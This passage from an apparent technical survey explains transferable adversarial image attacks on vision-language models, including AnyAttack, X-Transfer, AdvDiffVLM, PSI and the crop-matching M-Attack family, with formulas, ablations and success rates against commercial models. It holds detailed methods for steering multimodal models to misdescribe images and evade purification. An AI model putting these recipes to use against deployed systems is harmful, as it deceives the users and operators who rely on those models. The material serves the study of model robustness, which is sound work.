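The third change is a learned starting point. The attacker begins with a shared perturbation, adapts copies of it to several targets for a few steps, and moves the shared perturbation part of the way towards the average of the copies. For example, if a pixel's value is 2 in the shared perturbation and averages 6 across the adapted copies, moving halfway changes the shared value to 4. Repeating this over many targets produces a perturbation that adapts quickly to a new target.

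The views and the starting point account for most of the improvement. On new pictures with GPT-4o, the four views raised success from 38.0% to 51.0%, adding the weights raised it to 52.0%, and adding the learned start raised it to 61.7%. On Claude, adding the weights to the four views lowered success from 11.7% to 10.0%. The learned start helps most when the attack is short. After 50 passes through the source images, success on GPT-4o was 54.7% with it and 25.0% without it, while 300 passes without it gave 52.0%. The learned start uses the same idea as AnyAttack's pretraining, on a much smaller scale.

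More source images also raise the success rate on new pictures. With GPT-4o, it was 9% with 2 source images, 27% with 5, 42% with 10 and 62% with 20, so the limit may be well above 62%. But few of these successes closely match the target. Only 9.9% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained all three of the target's keywords, and 34.5% contained at least two.

### X-Transfer and a larger pool of encoders

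An attacker can also use many more surrogates for a universal perturbation, since it has to be computed only once. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised a single untargeted perturbation, with a budget of 12, to push any picture's embedding away from its original position on up to 64 CLIP-style encoders.

Using all the encoders at every step would be slow, so the attack chooses a few of them each time. It scores encoder $i$ as

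$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the loss, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. A high $R_i$ means that the perturbation still fails on that encoder. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely tried. After 100 choices, an encoder with $R_i=0.8$ and 50 uses scores 1.23, and one with $R_i=0.5$ and 5 uses scores 1.86, so the attack picks the second.

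Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool and measured how much of its normal classification accuracy each one lost. The average loss was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64, so the gains shrink as the pool grows. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16, instead of using the scoring rule, still gave an average loss of 66.9%. This suggests that the size of the pool matters much more than how the attack selects from it, although Huang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the scoring rule.

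Models that answer in text were more resistant. With the pool of 64, BLIP-2 lost 64% of its CIDEr score on MS-COCO, OpenFlamingo 53%, LLaVA 30% and MiniGPT-4 29%. These figures measure average loss of quality, so they are not comparable to per-image success rates. X-Transfer also has a targeted version that aims at a text description. According to Lu and colleagues, it covers only ten fixed descriptions, whereas TarVRoM-Attack accepts any target image.

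The perturbations often look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, although the objective does not specify any content. But the encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese.

### When training in advance pays off

When Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial images on one A100, AnyAttack was faster and used less memory than the per-image attacks. But AnyAttack also needs pretraining, so whether it saves time overall depends on the number of images. If each of the 520,000 pretraining steps took one second, pretraining on three GPUs would use about 18 GPU-days. At 22 seconds per image, M-Attack could make roughly 71,000 images with that much GPU time, though Zhao and colleagues timed it on a different GPU. An attacker who needs fewer images than that would save no time by training a generator from scratch.

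AnyAttack's weights are published, so later users only need to run forward passes. *VisInject* (2026) reuses the weights without retraining and describes attacking each new photograph as "essentially free." The target must still be an image, since AnyAttack has no mechanism for making a model produce a specific phrase.

A universal perturbation makes up for its upfront compute after far fewer images than a trained network does. With X-Transfer's pool of 16 encoders, optimisation took 0.3 GPU-days using one encoder per step and 8 GPU-days using all 16, with about equal results. TarVRoM-Attack updates its perturbation once for each pairing of 20 source images with four target views, so 300 passes make 24,000 updates, as many as M-Attack needs for 80 images. With a learned starting point, it runs 50 passes, which make 4,000 updates, as many as M-Attack needs for about 13 images. These counts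 exclude the compute used to learn the starting point.

For one target and a handful of pictures, optimising each image takes less computation and is more effective. A universal perturbation suits one target and hundreds of pictures. A generator is useful mainly when both the targets and the pictures keep changing and a low success rate is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues suggest using one for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on altered pictures so that it learns to resist them. This normally requires computationally intensive gradient calculations for every picture, which a generator would avoid. But a model trained on the output of a single generator might learn to resist only that generator's pattern and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

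## Adversarial images made by diffusion models, as in AdvDiffVLM

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) present an attack called AdvDiffVLM in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. It steers a diffusion model while the model redraws the source image. The diffusion model has learned to draw realistic pictures, whereas AnyAttack's generator learns only to produce perturbations. The researchers argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because they add unnatural noise, and that a diffusion model can add the target's content in a more natural form.

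### Steering the denoising

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 and noise makes up more of the mixture. The network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, a pixel value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 give $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$. A perfect estimate of the noise would recover the pixel in one step, as $(-0.2+0.6)/0.8=0.5$. The network's estimates are imperfect, so the model removes the noise over many small steps. It can start from pure noise to draw a new picture, or from a partly noised photograph to redraw that photograph.

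The estimate $\hat\eta$ also shows which way more probable pictures lie, because $-\hat\eta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ approximates the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, known as the score. By Bayes' rule, the score for pictures with some chosen content $c$ has one more term:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The attacker cannot compute the last term for the victim. AdvDiffVLM replaces it with $s\,g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the cosine similarity between the noisy picture and the target image on the surrogate encoders, and $s$ sets its strength. In standard notation, with $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, each step becomes

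$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\eta(x_t)+(1-\alpha_t)\,s\,g_t\right)$$

The second term removes noise and the third moves the picture towards the target. (The signs in the paper's own formulas conflict, but this is the only combination that does both.)

*AdvDiff* (Dai et al., 2024) used similar guidance to attack classifiers, steering the denoising with gradients from the classifier under attack. AdvDiffuser, which also attacks classifiers, adds a perturbation directly to the picture at each step. Guo and colleagues argue that this produces fine-grained noise that later denoising steps mostly remove. But their own guidance also adds a gradient to the picture, as the formula shows, so the two attacks differ mainly in the size and placement of the changes.

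### Attacking without a pixel budget

The resulting images are unrestricted, meaning they should look natural but need not stay within a per-pixel limit. *SCA* (2024), a paper on another diffusion attack, describes unrestricted attacks as changing features such as colour and texture. A small shift in the colour of a wall may alter thousands of pixel values by 30 and still be less noticeable than speckled noise of 10 on a clear sky.

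AdvDiffVLM sets no pixel budget for the finished image, so it doesn't guarantee that the changes stay within a fixed limit. A pixel budget is easy to check and holds rival attacks to the same limit. In AdvDiffVLM, how far the image changes depends on the guidance strength, the amount of starting noise and the number of rounds. Guo and colleagues found that raising the first two improved transfer but made the images look worse.

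Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, describe earlier unrestricted attacks as lacking transferability and use a diffusion model to try to fix this for classifiers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Transferable Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, apply the approach to vision-language pretraining models.

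### AdvDiffVLM's weights and mask

AdvDiffVLM first adds noise to the source image, up to 20% of the way through the noise schedule, so the main layout survives. It then denoises the image with guidance from four CLIP encoders, two of them vision transformers and two convolutional networks. It repeats this process for ten rounds, starting each new round from the previous round's output.

The four surrogates do not have equal influence. If $L_i(t)$ is the similarity to the target on surrogate $i$ at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of surrogates, the weight of surrogate $i$ is

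$$w_i(t)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\tau L_j(t+1)/L_j(t+2)\big)}{N\exp\big(\tau L_i(t+1)/L_i(t+2)\big)}$$

Step numbers count down during denoising, so the ratio compares the latest similarity with the one before it. A surrogate whose similarity is rising fast gets less weight, which lets the others catch up. With two surrogates and $\tau=2$ (the paper's value), the weights are 0.91 and 1.11 if the similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.55 on the first and stays at 0.50 on the second. A 10% rise is large for a single step, so the weights usually stay close to 1. In ablations, adaptive weights did somewhat better than equal ones, and both did better than a single surrogate.

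The mask protects the parts of the source image that matter most to its appearance. Grad-CAM scores each part of the image by how much it contributes to a classifier's decision for the correct label. At each denoising step, the attacker picks a random position, favoring high-scoring parts, and restores a small square around it from the noised source image. The attack limits the scores to between 0.3 and 0.7 before turning them into probabilities, so the most important spot is only about 2.3 times as likely to be restored as the least important, and every part of the image can still change. AdvDiffuser uses the Grad-CAM map itself as the mask, which Guo and colleagues say restricts changes too much for a targeted attack.

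After one round, the mask lowered LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features, from 0.269 to 0.236. It also slightly reduced transfer. Without the mask, recognisable pieces of the target appeared in particular parts of the image.

### AdvDiffVLM's own results

Guo and colleagues took their source images from the 2017 contest and had Stable Diffusion draw 1,000 MS-COCO captions as targets. An attack succeeded if the victim's description included the target's main object. The budgeted attacks used the same four surrogates and a budget of 16:

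| Attack | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum with four surrogates | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 69 |
| SSA-CWA | 23.3% | 20.6% | 40.7% | 20.4% | 1,225 |
| SIA-CWA | 51.8% | 47.8% | 89.5% | 40.6% | 732 |
| AdvDiffuser, adaptive weights | 10.4% | 9.6% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 602 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 66.7% | 58.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 139 |

SIA-CWA combines the common-weakness method with SIA, the input transformation that also strengthened attacks on retrieval. It comes close to AdvDiffVLM on LLaVA and Img2LLM. The two are also fairly close on commercial models, at 35% and 37% on GPT-4V, 12% and 17% on Gemini, 25% and 26% on Copilot, and 50% and 58% on ERNIE Bot. These tests used 100 pictures, so all of these gaps could be due to chance.

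The diffusion model does not make up for a lack of surrogates. With a single CLIP encoder, AdvDiffVLM raised the similarity between BLIP-2's answer and the target caption from 0.493 for unaltered images to only 0.528, slightly below SIA's 0.533. With four encoders, it reached 0.644.

AdvDiffVLM was five to nine times as fast as SIA-CWA and SSA-CWA on an A100 graphics card, but it is slow compared with M-Attack, which takes 22 seconds on an RTX 4090.

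AdvDiffVLM's lead in image quality depends on the measure. Its LPIPS of 0.293 is barely better than the 0.299 of SIA with a plain ensemble. Its lead is clearer on BRISQUE, which scores a picture for noise and blur without comparing it to the original. Lower BRISQUE scores are better, and AdvDiffVLM scores 33 against 56 for SIA-CWA, though AdvDiffuser beats both with 15.

### Two retests

In the M-Attack paper, Li and colleagues tested AdvDiffVLM on newer commercial models. It had a success rate of only 2% on GPT-4o, 1% on Gemini 2.0 and 0% on Claude 3.5, and it changed the pixels more than any other method they tested.

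A second retest gives a less bleak result. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, ran AdvDiffVLM and seven other attacks with the same three CLIP encoders as surrogates. All three papers also ran SSA-CWA, which makes it a useful point of reference:

| Test by | Victim model | AdvDiffVLM | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | 58.6% | 20.6% |
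| Yao and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | 29.1% | 12.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 13.1% | 4.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 | 1% | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 0% | 5% |

AdvDiffVLM beats SSA-CWA in two of the three papers and loses to it in the M-Attack paper. Newer victim models probably don't explain the difference, because AdvDiffVLM did better on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4o.

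The choice of target images probably affects the success rate only a little. An image made from a short caption may have a clearer subject than a photograph, and clear subjects transfer more easily. But when Yao and colleagues cropped the target images to their main object, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 rose only from 73.8% to 81.4%.

The scoring method does not explain the near-zero results either. Li and colleagues used a lenient similarity threshold of 0.3, and AdvDiffVLM had the same rates of 2%, 1% and 0% on the loosest keyword test, which is about as easy as naming the main object. AttackVLM, which hardly affects these models, passed that test on 4–9% of pictures, presumably through chance matches. An attack with no effect should have scored about as well as AttackVLM, so AdvDiffVLM's lower scores hint at an unreported difference in how Li and colleagues ran it.

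Different surrogate encoders may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues gave AdvDiffVLM the encoders specified in its paper, while Yao and colleagues replaced the two convolutional ones with a larger vision transformer, which M-Attack also uses. Their test treats all the attacks alike, so its 4–15% on commercial models is the better estimate of AdvDiffVLM's performance. M-Attack reached 71–78% on three of the same models and 12% on Claude 3.5.

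### Matching regions during denoising, in PSI

Yao and colleagues also present their own diffusion attack, Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), which does about as well as the best budgeted attacks. It is based on the idea that an image is more likely to transfer if it matches the target on the surrogate and also resembles a natural photograph. The surrogate and victim were both trained on natural photographs, so their outputs should agree most on images of that kind.

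Like AdvDiffVLM, PSI starts by adding noise to the source image up to the 20% point. At each denoising step, it matches one region of the current picture to one region of the target. The target region starts as a box that an object-detection model draws around a prominent object, and it grows until it covers the whole target. To choose the region of the current picture, PSI draws four at random and keeps the one most similar to the target region.

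To keep the picture close to the source, PSI records the noise that would lead the diffusion model back to it. If $\hat x_t$ and $\hat x_{t-1}$ are noisy versions of the source, $\mu$ is the model's prediction for the next step and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise, PSI stores

$$\hat\eta_t=\frac{\hat x_{t-1}-\mu(\hat x_t,t)}{\sigma_t}$$

and adds $\sigma_t\hat\eta_t$ back during the attack. Suppose that a value should be 0.50 at the next step, the model predicts 0.44, and $\sigma_t=0.1$. The stored noise is 0.6. If earlier perturbations change the prediction to 0.46, adding back 0.06 gives 0.52, so the details of the source return and only the effect of the attack remains.

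Removing one part at a time shows where the success comes from:

| Version of PSI | Success on GPT-5 | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 22.1 |
| Without diffusion, budget of 16 | 75.5% | 51.5 |
| Without diffusion, budget of 12 | 65.5% | 42.5 |
| One fixed match instead of changing regions | 22.8% | 22.3 |
| Random choice of source region | 71.3% | 25.6 |

The diffusion model adds only 3 points to the success rate and mainly makes the picture look cleaner. The changing regions add 56 points. This probably explains why AdvDiffVLM, which always matches the whole target, does so much worse.

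Spreading the perturbation over the denoising steps also helps. When PSI perturbed the picture only at the first step, success on GPT-5 fell to 57.2% and the visual difference rose slightly. Yao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a perturbation's effect on the match grows in proportion to its size, while the loss of naturalness grows with the square of its size. A change of 10 in one step then produces a loss of 100, while ten changes of 1 produce a total loss of 10. An even spread is best only if all steps are equally effective and equally damaging to naturalness, which may not be true of real denoising steps.

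The evidence that naturalness itself improves transfer is weaker. Yao and colleagues scored images from all the older attacks on how well they fit the distribution of natural pictures, then grouped them by score. The attack success rate on GPT-5 was 14.7% in the lowest group, 36.2% in the middle group and 52.3% in the highest. Each group mixes images from different attacks, so the trend may only show that attacks with better matching also score higher on naturalness.

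PSI conveys the target's main subject but few of its textures or fine details, and the changes it makes become visible on smooth source images.

### Comparing images that have no common budget

Whether budgeted or unrestricted images rank as more altered can depend on the measure. In the M-Attack paper's measurements, AdvDiffVLM changed pixel values by 16.3 on average, more than a budget of 16 allows for any single value. The root-mean-square change, which gives extra weight to large changes, was 24, so some values must have changed by more than 24. By this standard, AdvDiffVLM's images are the most altered of all. But pixel differences are a poor guide to what people see, which is why researchers began making unrestricted images.

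Yao and colleagues measured perceptual distance and image quality, and asked GPT-5 directly whether each picture had been manipulated:

| Attack | Success on GPT-5 | LPIPS | BRISQUE | Flagged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 24.5% | 0.478 | 68.3 | 100% |
| M-Attack | 73.8% | 0.209 | 47.7 | 97% |
| FOA-Attack | 75.8% | 0.217 | 50.4 | 100% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 13.1% | 0.214 | 22.6 | 93% |
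| PSI | 78.6% | 0.192 | 22.1 | 82% |

AdvDiffVLM's images are no closer to their originals than M-Attack's by LPIPS, but they have much less visible noise by BRISQUE. These values can only be compared within one paper, since Guo and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.293 for AdvDiffVLM. AnyAttack's images score much worse than M-Attack's on both measures at the same budget of 16, which agrees with the test in which people picked out altered images.

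GPT-5 flagged most of the diffusion images too, but none of the clean ones. It often pointed to unnatural relations between objects, unclear boundaries or distorted shapes. Claude 3.5 flagged at most 4% of the images from any attack except AnyAttack. A model asked only to describe an image may also mention an "overlay" or "artifact". When Yao and colleagues stopped counting such answers as successes, PSI's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 78.6% to 62.8%, M-Attack's from 73.8% to 54.5% and AdvDiffVLM's from 13.1% to 8.9%.

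Human judgement would be the most direct test, but both diffusion papers rely on automatic measures and example pictures. A fair experiment would tune pixel and diffusion attacks to succeed equally often, show people images from each, and count how many of each they spot. PSI's ablation comes closest, though with an automatic measure, because it keeps the surrogates and the matching the same. Lowering the pixel version's budget from 16 to 12 reduced its success rate by 10 points, and its BRISQUE score was still nearly twice the diffusion version's.

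Diffusion attacks have their clearest advantage over pixel attacks when images are purified. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025), which presents another diffusion attack, describes pixel attacks as easy to notice and defend against. In Guo and colleagues' tests on four open models, AdvDiffVLM still succeeded on 10–18% of images after DiffPure had cleaned them, compared with 1.5–4% for SIA-CWA. On GPT-5, PSI's success rate fell from 78.6% to 34.2% after purification.

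DiffPure is a favourable test for these attacks, however, because it adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, much as the attacks do. Guo and colleagues set it to 15% of the noise schedule, and AdvDiffVLM built its perturbation while denoising from 20%. The attacks' advantage is less consistent against other defences. JPEG compression reduced the similarity between BLIP-2's answers and the target by 0.02 for AdvDiffVLM and 0.07 for SIA-CWA. But on GPT-5, JPEG compression lowered the scores of both PSI and FOA-Attack by about 14 points, and blurring lowered both by about 17.

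## Matching random crops to a target image, as in M-Attack

Most of PSI's success comes from matching a different region at each step. M-Attack, which Li and colleagues released in March 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year, does something similar without a diffusion model or an object detector. At each step, the attacker takes a random crop of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and adjusts the picture to bring the crop's embedding closer to the target image's.

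### The loss and the update

With $C_i$ as the random crop and enlargement at step $i$, M-Attack tries to raise the average similarity

$$L_i(\delta)=\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(f_j(C_i(x+\delta)),\,f_j(C_i'(x_t))\big)$$

The encoders $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are CLIP vision transformers with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. $C_i'$ is a separate random crop of the target image, though another version of the attack uses the whole target. The attacker then takes a step along the sign of the gradient of $L_i$ and projects the result back into the perturbation budget, as in other iterative attacks.

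Pixels outside the current crop have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero and they keep their values for that step.

Each crop covers between 50% and 100% of the picture's area. A square crop with half the area of a 224-pixel picture is about 158 pixels wide, and resizing enlarges it 1.4 times. A patch 32 pixels wide then covers about 23 pixels of the original picture's width, and the boundaries between patches fall in new places. Over 300 steps, the encoders process the perturbation at many sizes and alignments.

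Later attacks kept much of this design. FRA-Attack also uses random crops and three CLIP encoders with 224-pixel inputs (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) lists M-Attack's three encoders among the surrogates of FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and its own O-Attack. Sharing encoders makes comparisons among these attacks fairer, but a finding they all share may depend on those three encoders.

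### Why changes build up in the centre

Li and colleagues set two conditions on the regions $\hat x_i$ and $\hat x_j$ that the attack crops at two different steps:

$$\hat x_i\cap\hat x_j\neq\varnothing,\qquad |\hat x_i\cup\hat x_j|>|\hat x_i|$$

The regions cropped at successive steps must overlap so that the steps work on some of the same pixels. Each region must also include some area that the other lacks, so that the attack doesn't solve the same problem repeatedly.

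Two crops that each cover more than half the picture always overlap. They usually meet the condition on new area too, but a small crop can lie entirely inside a large one. Matching whole images meets the overlap condition at every step but never the condition on new area.

Changes build up in the centre because more of the crops cover it. A 158-pixel crop can start at any of 67 positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture. The central square, 92 pixels wide, lies inside every such crop. A pixel 33 places in from the top and left edges lies inside about a quarter of them, and a corner pixel lies inside only one of the 4,489 possible crops. If all 300 crops had this size, a central pixel would receive 300 updates, the pixel near the edges about 77, and the corner pixel probably none. Larger crops reduce the difference but don't remove it.

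A change in the centre therefore has to work in many different crops, while a change near the edge appears in fewer of them. Li and colleagues expect the target's main content to gather in the centre and more varied detail to appear towards the edges. In their abstract, they also describe the attack as concentrating its changes on "semantically rich areas." But a crop's position doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so the extra updates fall on the main object only if it is near the middle.

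### Results on commercial models

In a test on 100 images with a budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. Li and colleagues also report success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5 and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

These rates mostly reflect the target's general subject. On each of the three main victims, at most 13% of descriptions contained every keyword for the target. Answers can also describe the target but include parts of the source, as *One Attack to Fool Them All* shows with examples from later attacks of this family.

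The ranking of victim models has since reversed. Among models from late 2026, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on GPT-6 Astra, and Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of only 24% on GPT-6 Luna. All the target's keywords appeared in 30% of descriptions from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10% from GPT-6 Astra. Evidently, neither Claude 3.5's resistance nor GPT-4o's weakness was a lasting property of its developer's models. The two papers used different judge models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

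Small differences in success rate between runs mean little. Zhao and colleagues report using a step size of 1 in their main comparison, where M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. When they measured it again at that step size in their test of step sizes, it succeeded 35% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 31% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What happens without each part

Li and colleagues compared cropping both pictures with cropping only the source and with cropping neither. A summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes gives the success rates below. Only the last row can be matched to figures in the March 2025 paper, so the others are less certain:

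| What the attack matches | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source to whole target | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Source crop to whole target | 93% | 83% | 22% |
| Source crop to target crop | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from cropping the source image. Cropping the target as well gains 2 points on GPT-4o and 4 on Claude 3.5 but loses 5 on Gemini 2.0. With 100 images, all three differences could be due to chance.

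Zhao and colleagues point out that the two crops affect the calculation differently. Cropping the source changes which pixels the encoder receives, and so which part of the perturbation is updated, while cropping the target changes the embedding that the attack aims for. If the target shows a dog on a beach, one crop may contain mostly dog and the next mostly sand, so their embeddings will differ. That variety could help, because several crops capture the target more fully than one vector does. It could also pull the perturbation towards background that a description of the image would leave out. The table suggests that this benefit and harm roughly cancel.

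Using one encoder instead of three lowered M-Attack's scores by about 40%. Li and colleagues attribute this to encoders with large patches capturing whole objects and those with small patches capturing detail. According to their conference slides, combining cropping with the ensemble improves results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The table shows part of this interaction, since an ensemble without crops succeeds on only 5% of pictures with GPT-4o.

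Partial views may also explain why rotation and translation worked fairly well in place of crops, while colour changes did not. Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, so the encoder sees only part of it, as it does with a crop. A colour change leaves the whole picture visible and in the same position.

This pattern fits the condition that each view should bring in new area, but rotation and translation also move the picture relative to the encoder's grid of patches. The perturbation may therefore transfer better either because each part of it has to resemble the target or because it has to work under many alignments. Testing random resizing and padding could distinguish these explanations, since it changes the alignment while keeping the whole picture in view.

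### Higher similarity and lower transfer

Whole-image matching reaches the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but transfers worst. Its similarity rises quickly and then levels off, while that of crop matching rises more slowly. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that whole-image matching exploits features of the surrogates that other models don't share.

The higher similarity is by itself weak evidence of overfitting, because whole-image matching is an easier problem. It gives the encoders the same view of the same two images at every step, whereas crop matching has to improve many views at once and, in the main version, match a target that changes between steps. Crop matching would probably reach a lower similarity even if neither kind of perturbation overfitted. The evidence for overfitting has to come from high similarity on the surrogates together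 with failure on the victims.

If random crops limit overfitting, longer optimisation should keep improving transfer. In the classifier tests, repeated steps on a fixed picture transferred less well than a single large step. With M-Attack, however, Zhao and colleagues report that success drops notably if the attacker stops after 100 or 200 steps. This fits the prediction, but a stronger test would run whole-image matching for the same numbers of steps and check whether its transfer peaks early.

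Whole-image matching failed almost completely even when it used three encoders with different patch sizes. If the overfitting were only to the peculiarities of one encoder, adding the others should have helped a good deal. All three encoders shared the same framing of the picture, so much of the overfitting may be to that one view. PSI's ablation is consistent with this, since PSI also lost most of its success when one fixed match replaced its changing regions.

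Zhao and colleagues found that an attack can depend strongly on one view. They held the target crop fixed and compared the gradients from two random source crops over their shared pixels. The cosine similarity was below 0.1 even when the crops overlapped by 60%. In M-Attack, where the target crop changes too, the similarity between successive gradients was close to zero. A small shift in the crop changes the content of every patch in a vision transformer's grid, and attention then spreads each change to all the other patches.

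Zhao and colleagues model the gradient from a crop as a shared part $\mu$, which all views have in common, plus a part $\xi_i$ specific to that view:

$$g_i=\mu+\xi_i$$

If two such gradients have a similarity of 0.1 and their specific parts are unrelated, the specific part is about three times as long as the shared one. A fixed view adds the same $\xi$ at every step, so after 300 equal steps the total specific part is still three times as long as the total shared part. With random crops, the specific parts point in different directions and largely cancel. If $\mu$ has length 1, the shared parts add up to 300 and the specific parts to only about $3\sqrt{300}\approx52$. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the real attack takes the sign of each gradient, limits the result and changes the image at each step, but they show how an attack could transfer better by using gradients that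 have little similarity.

Because of this disagreement, much of the movement in M-Attack's pixels may be noise. Their measured average change is about 8, the same as for pixels that move up or down by 1 at random within a limit of 16. At a step size of 0.25, 300 steps in random directions would typically move a pixel by about 4, whereas a steady gradient would take it to the limit in 64 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that this smaller step size reduced M-Attack's success on Gemini 3.8 Flash from 87% to 46%, as one would expect if the gradients kept changing direction.

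All this supports a broader form of Li and colleagues' explanation, in which whole-image matching fits the perturbation to one view of the image as well as to the particular encoders. Two measurements would test this. One is to shift a finished whole-image perturbation by a few pixels and score it again on the same surrogate, which would show how much it depends on the view. The other is to use an encoder outside the ensemble to score perturbations made with and without crops, which would show how much each depends on the surrogates.

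Surrogate similarity can still be informative when the attack stays the same. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) splits one later attack's results into successes and failures and compares the unaltered source and target images. On all 12 victim models, the source and target were slightly more similar in the successful pairs. This doesn't show that choosing a more similar source would raise the success rate, because pairs that CLIP scores as similar may share content that other models also tend to confuse.

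### What cropping adds to older transformations

Attackers had randomly transformed images between steps for years before M-Attack, but mostly in ways that kept the whole image visible. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that these methods preferred transformations that left the classifier's loss nearly unchanged. Resizing, padding and scaling usually have little effect on the loss, but a crop may remove the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Wei and colleagues add that more drastic transformations make the gradient fluctuate violently in an untargeted attack, where no chosen category gives the steps a common direction.

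They therefore used random crops in a targeted attack on classifiers, called Self-Universality. The attacker crops the clean picture, enlarges the crop and adds the complete perturbation on top. With $J$ as the classification loss for the target category $y_t$, and $h$ as the output of one of the surrogate's intermediate layers, the attack minimises

$$J(f(x+\delta),y_t)+J(f(C(x)+\delta),y_t)-\lambda\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(C(x)+\delta)\big)$$

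The two classification terms make the perturbation produce the target category on the whole picture and on the crop. The last term makes the surrogate represent the whole picture and the crop similarly, which should happen if the perturbation outweighs the picture beneath it. On pictures from the 2017 contest, the attack improved on the best earlier results by 12%.

M-Attack applies the crop after adding the perturbation, so the encoder receives $C(x+\delta)$. Self-Universality uses $C(x)+\delta$, which keeps the perturbation complete and at its original size while the background changes. In M-Attack, most crops cut off part of the perturbation and enlarge the rest. Large pieces of the perturbation therefore have to convey the target without the rest, but each piece always stays over the same part of the source image.

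Wei and colleagues argue that perturbations that work on many pictures also tend to work on many models. They made one targeted perturbation per picture on the classifier DenseNet-121, added it to all the other pictures and counted how many the classifier then put in the target category. Perturbations made with random resizing and padding, blurred gradients and momentum worked on more pictures than those made with plain repeated steps, and earlier research had found that they also transferred better to other models.

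M-Attack's perturbations carry over to unseen models, but they almost never worked on new pictures in the universal-perturbation tests. Something other than universality across pictures must therefore make them transfer between models.

Random crops and matching one image's embedding to another's both predate 2025. In their conference abstract, Li and colleagues acknowledge earlier use of plain source-target matching and claim novelty for their analysis connecting the optimisation to the content of the perturbation. M-Attack's practical novelty was cropping the altered picture and matching each crop to a target image on several encoders. The target could then be any photograph, whereas Self-Universality required one of the surrogate's existing categories.

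## Averaging over many crops, as in M-Attack-V2

M-Attack uses one random crop per step, and different crops of the same picture give gradients that have little in common. Zhao and colleagues published M-Attack-V2 in February 2026 to fix this, and revised the paper in October with results on GPT-6 models. The new attack averages the gradients from ten crops at each step, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and gives the picture a steadier target. It also uses a different set of encoders. Its success rate on GPT-6 Astra was 60%, compared with 40% for M-Attack.

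### Why overlapping crops disagree

Even source crops that show nearly the same thing produce very different gradients. Zhao and colleagues found that gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap between two crops dropped under 0.8.

The cause is the fixed patch grid of a vision transformer. The first layer multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix $W$ to get the patch's vector. If $h_p$ is the gradient at the vector of patch $p$, the gradient at the pixel in position $j$ of that patch is

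$$w_j^{\top}h_p$$

where $w_j$ is the column of $W$ for that position. When the crop moves, a pixel lands in a different position and gets a different $w_j$. The patch also contains a different piece of the picture, so $h_p$ changes too.

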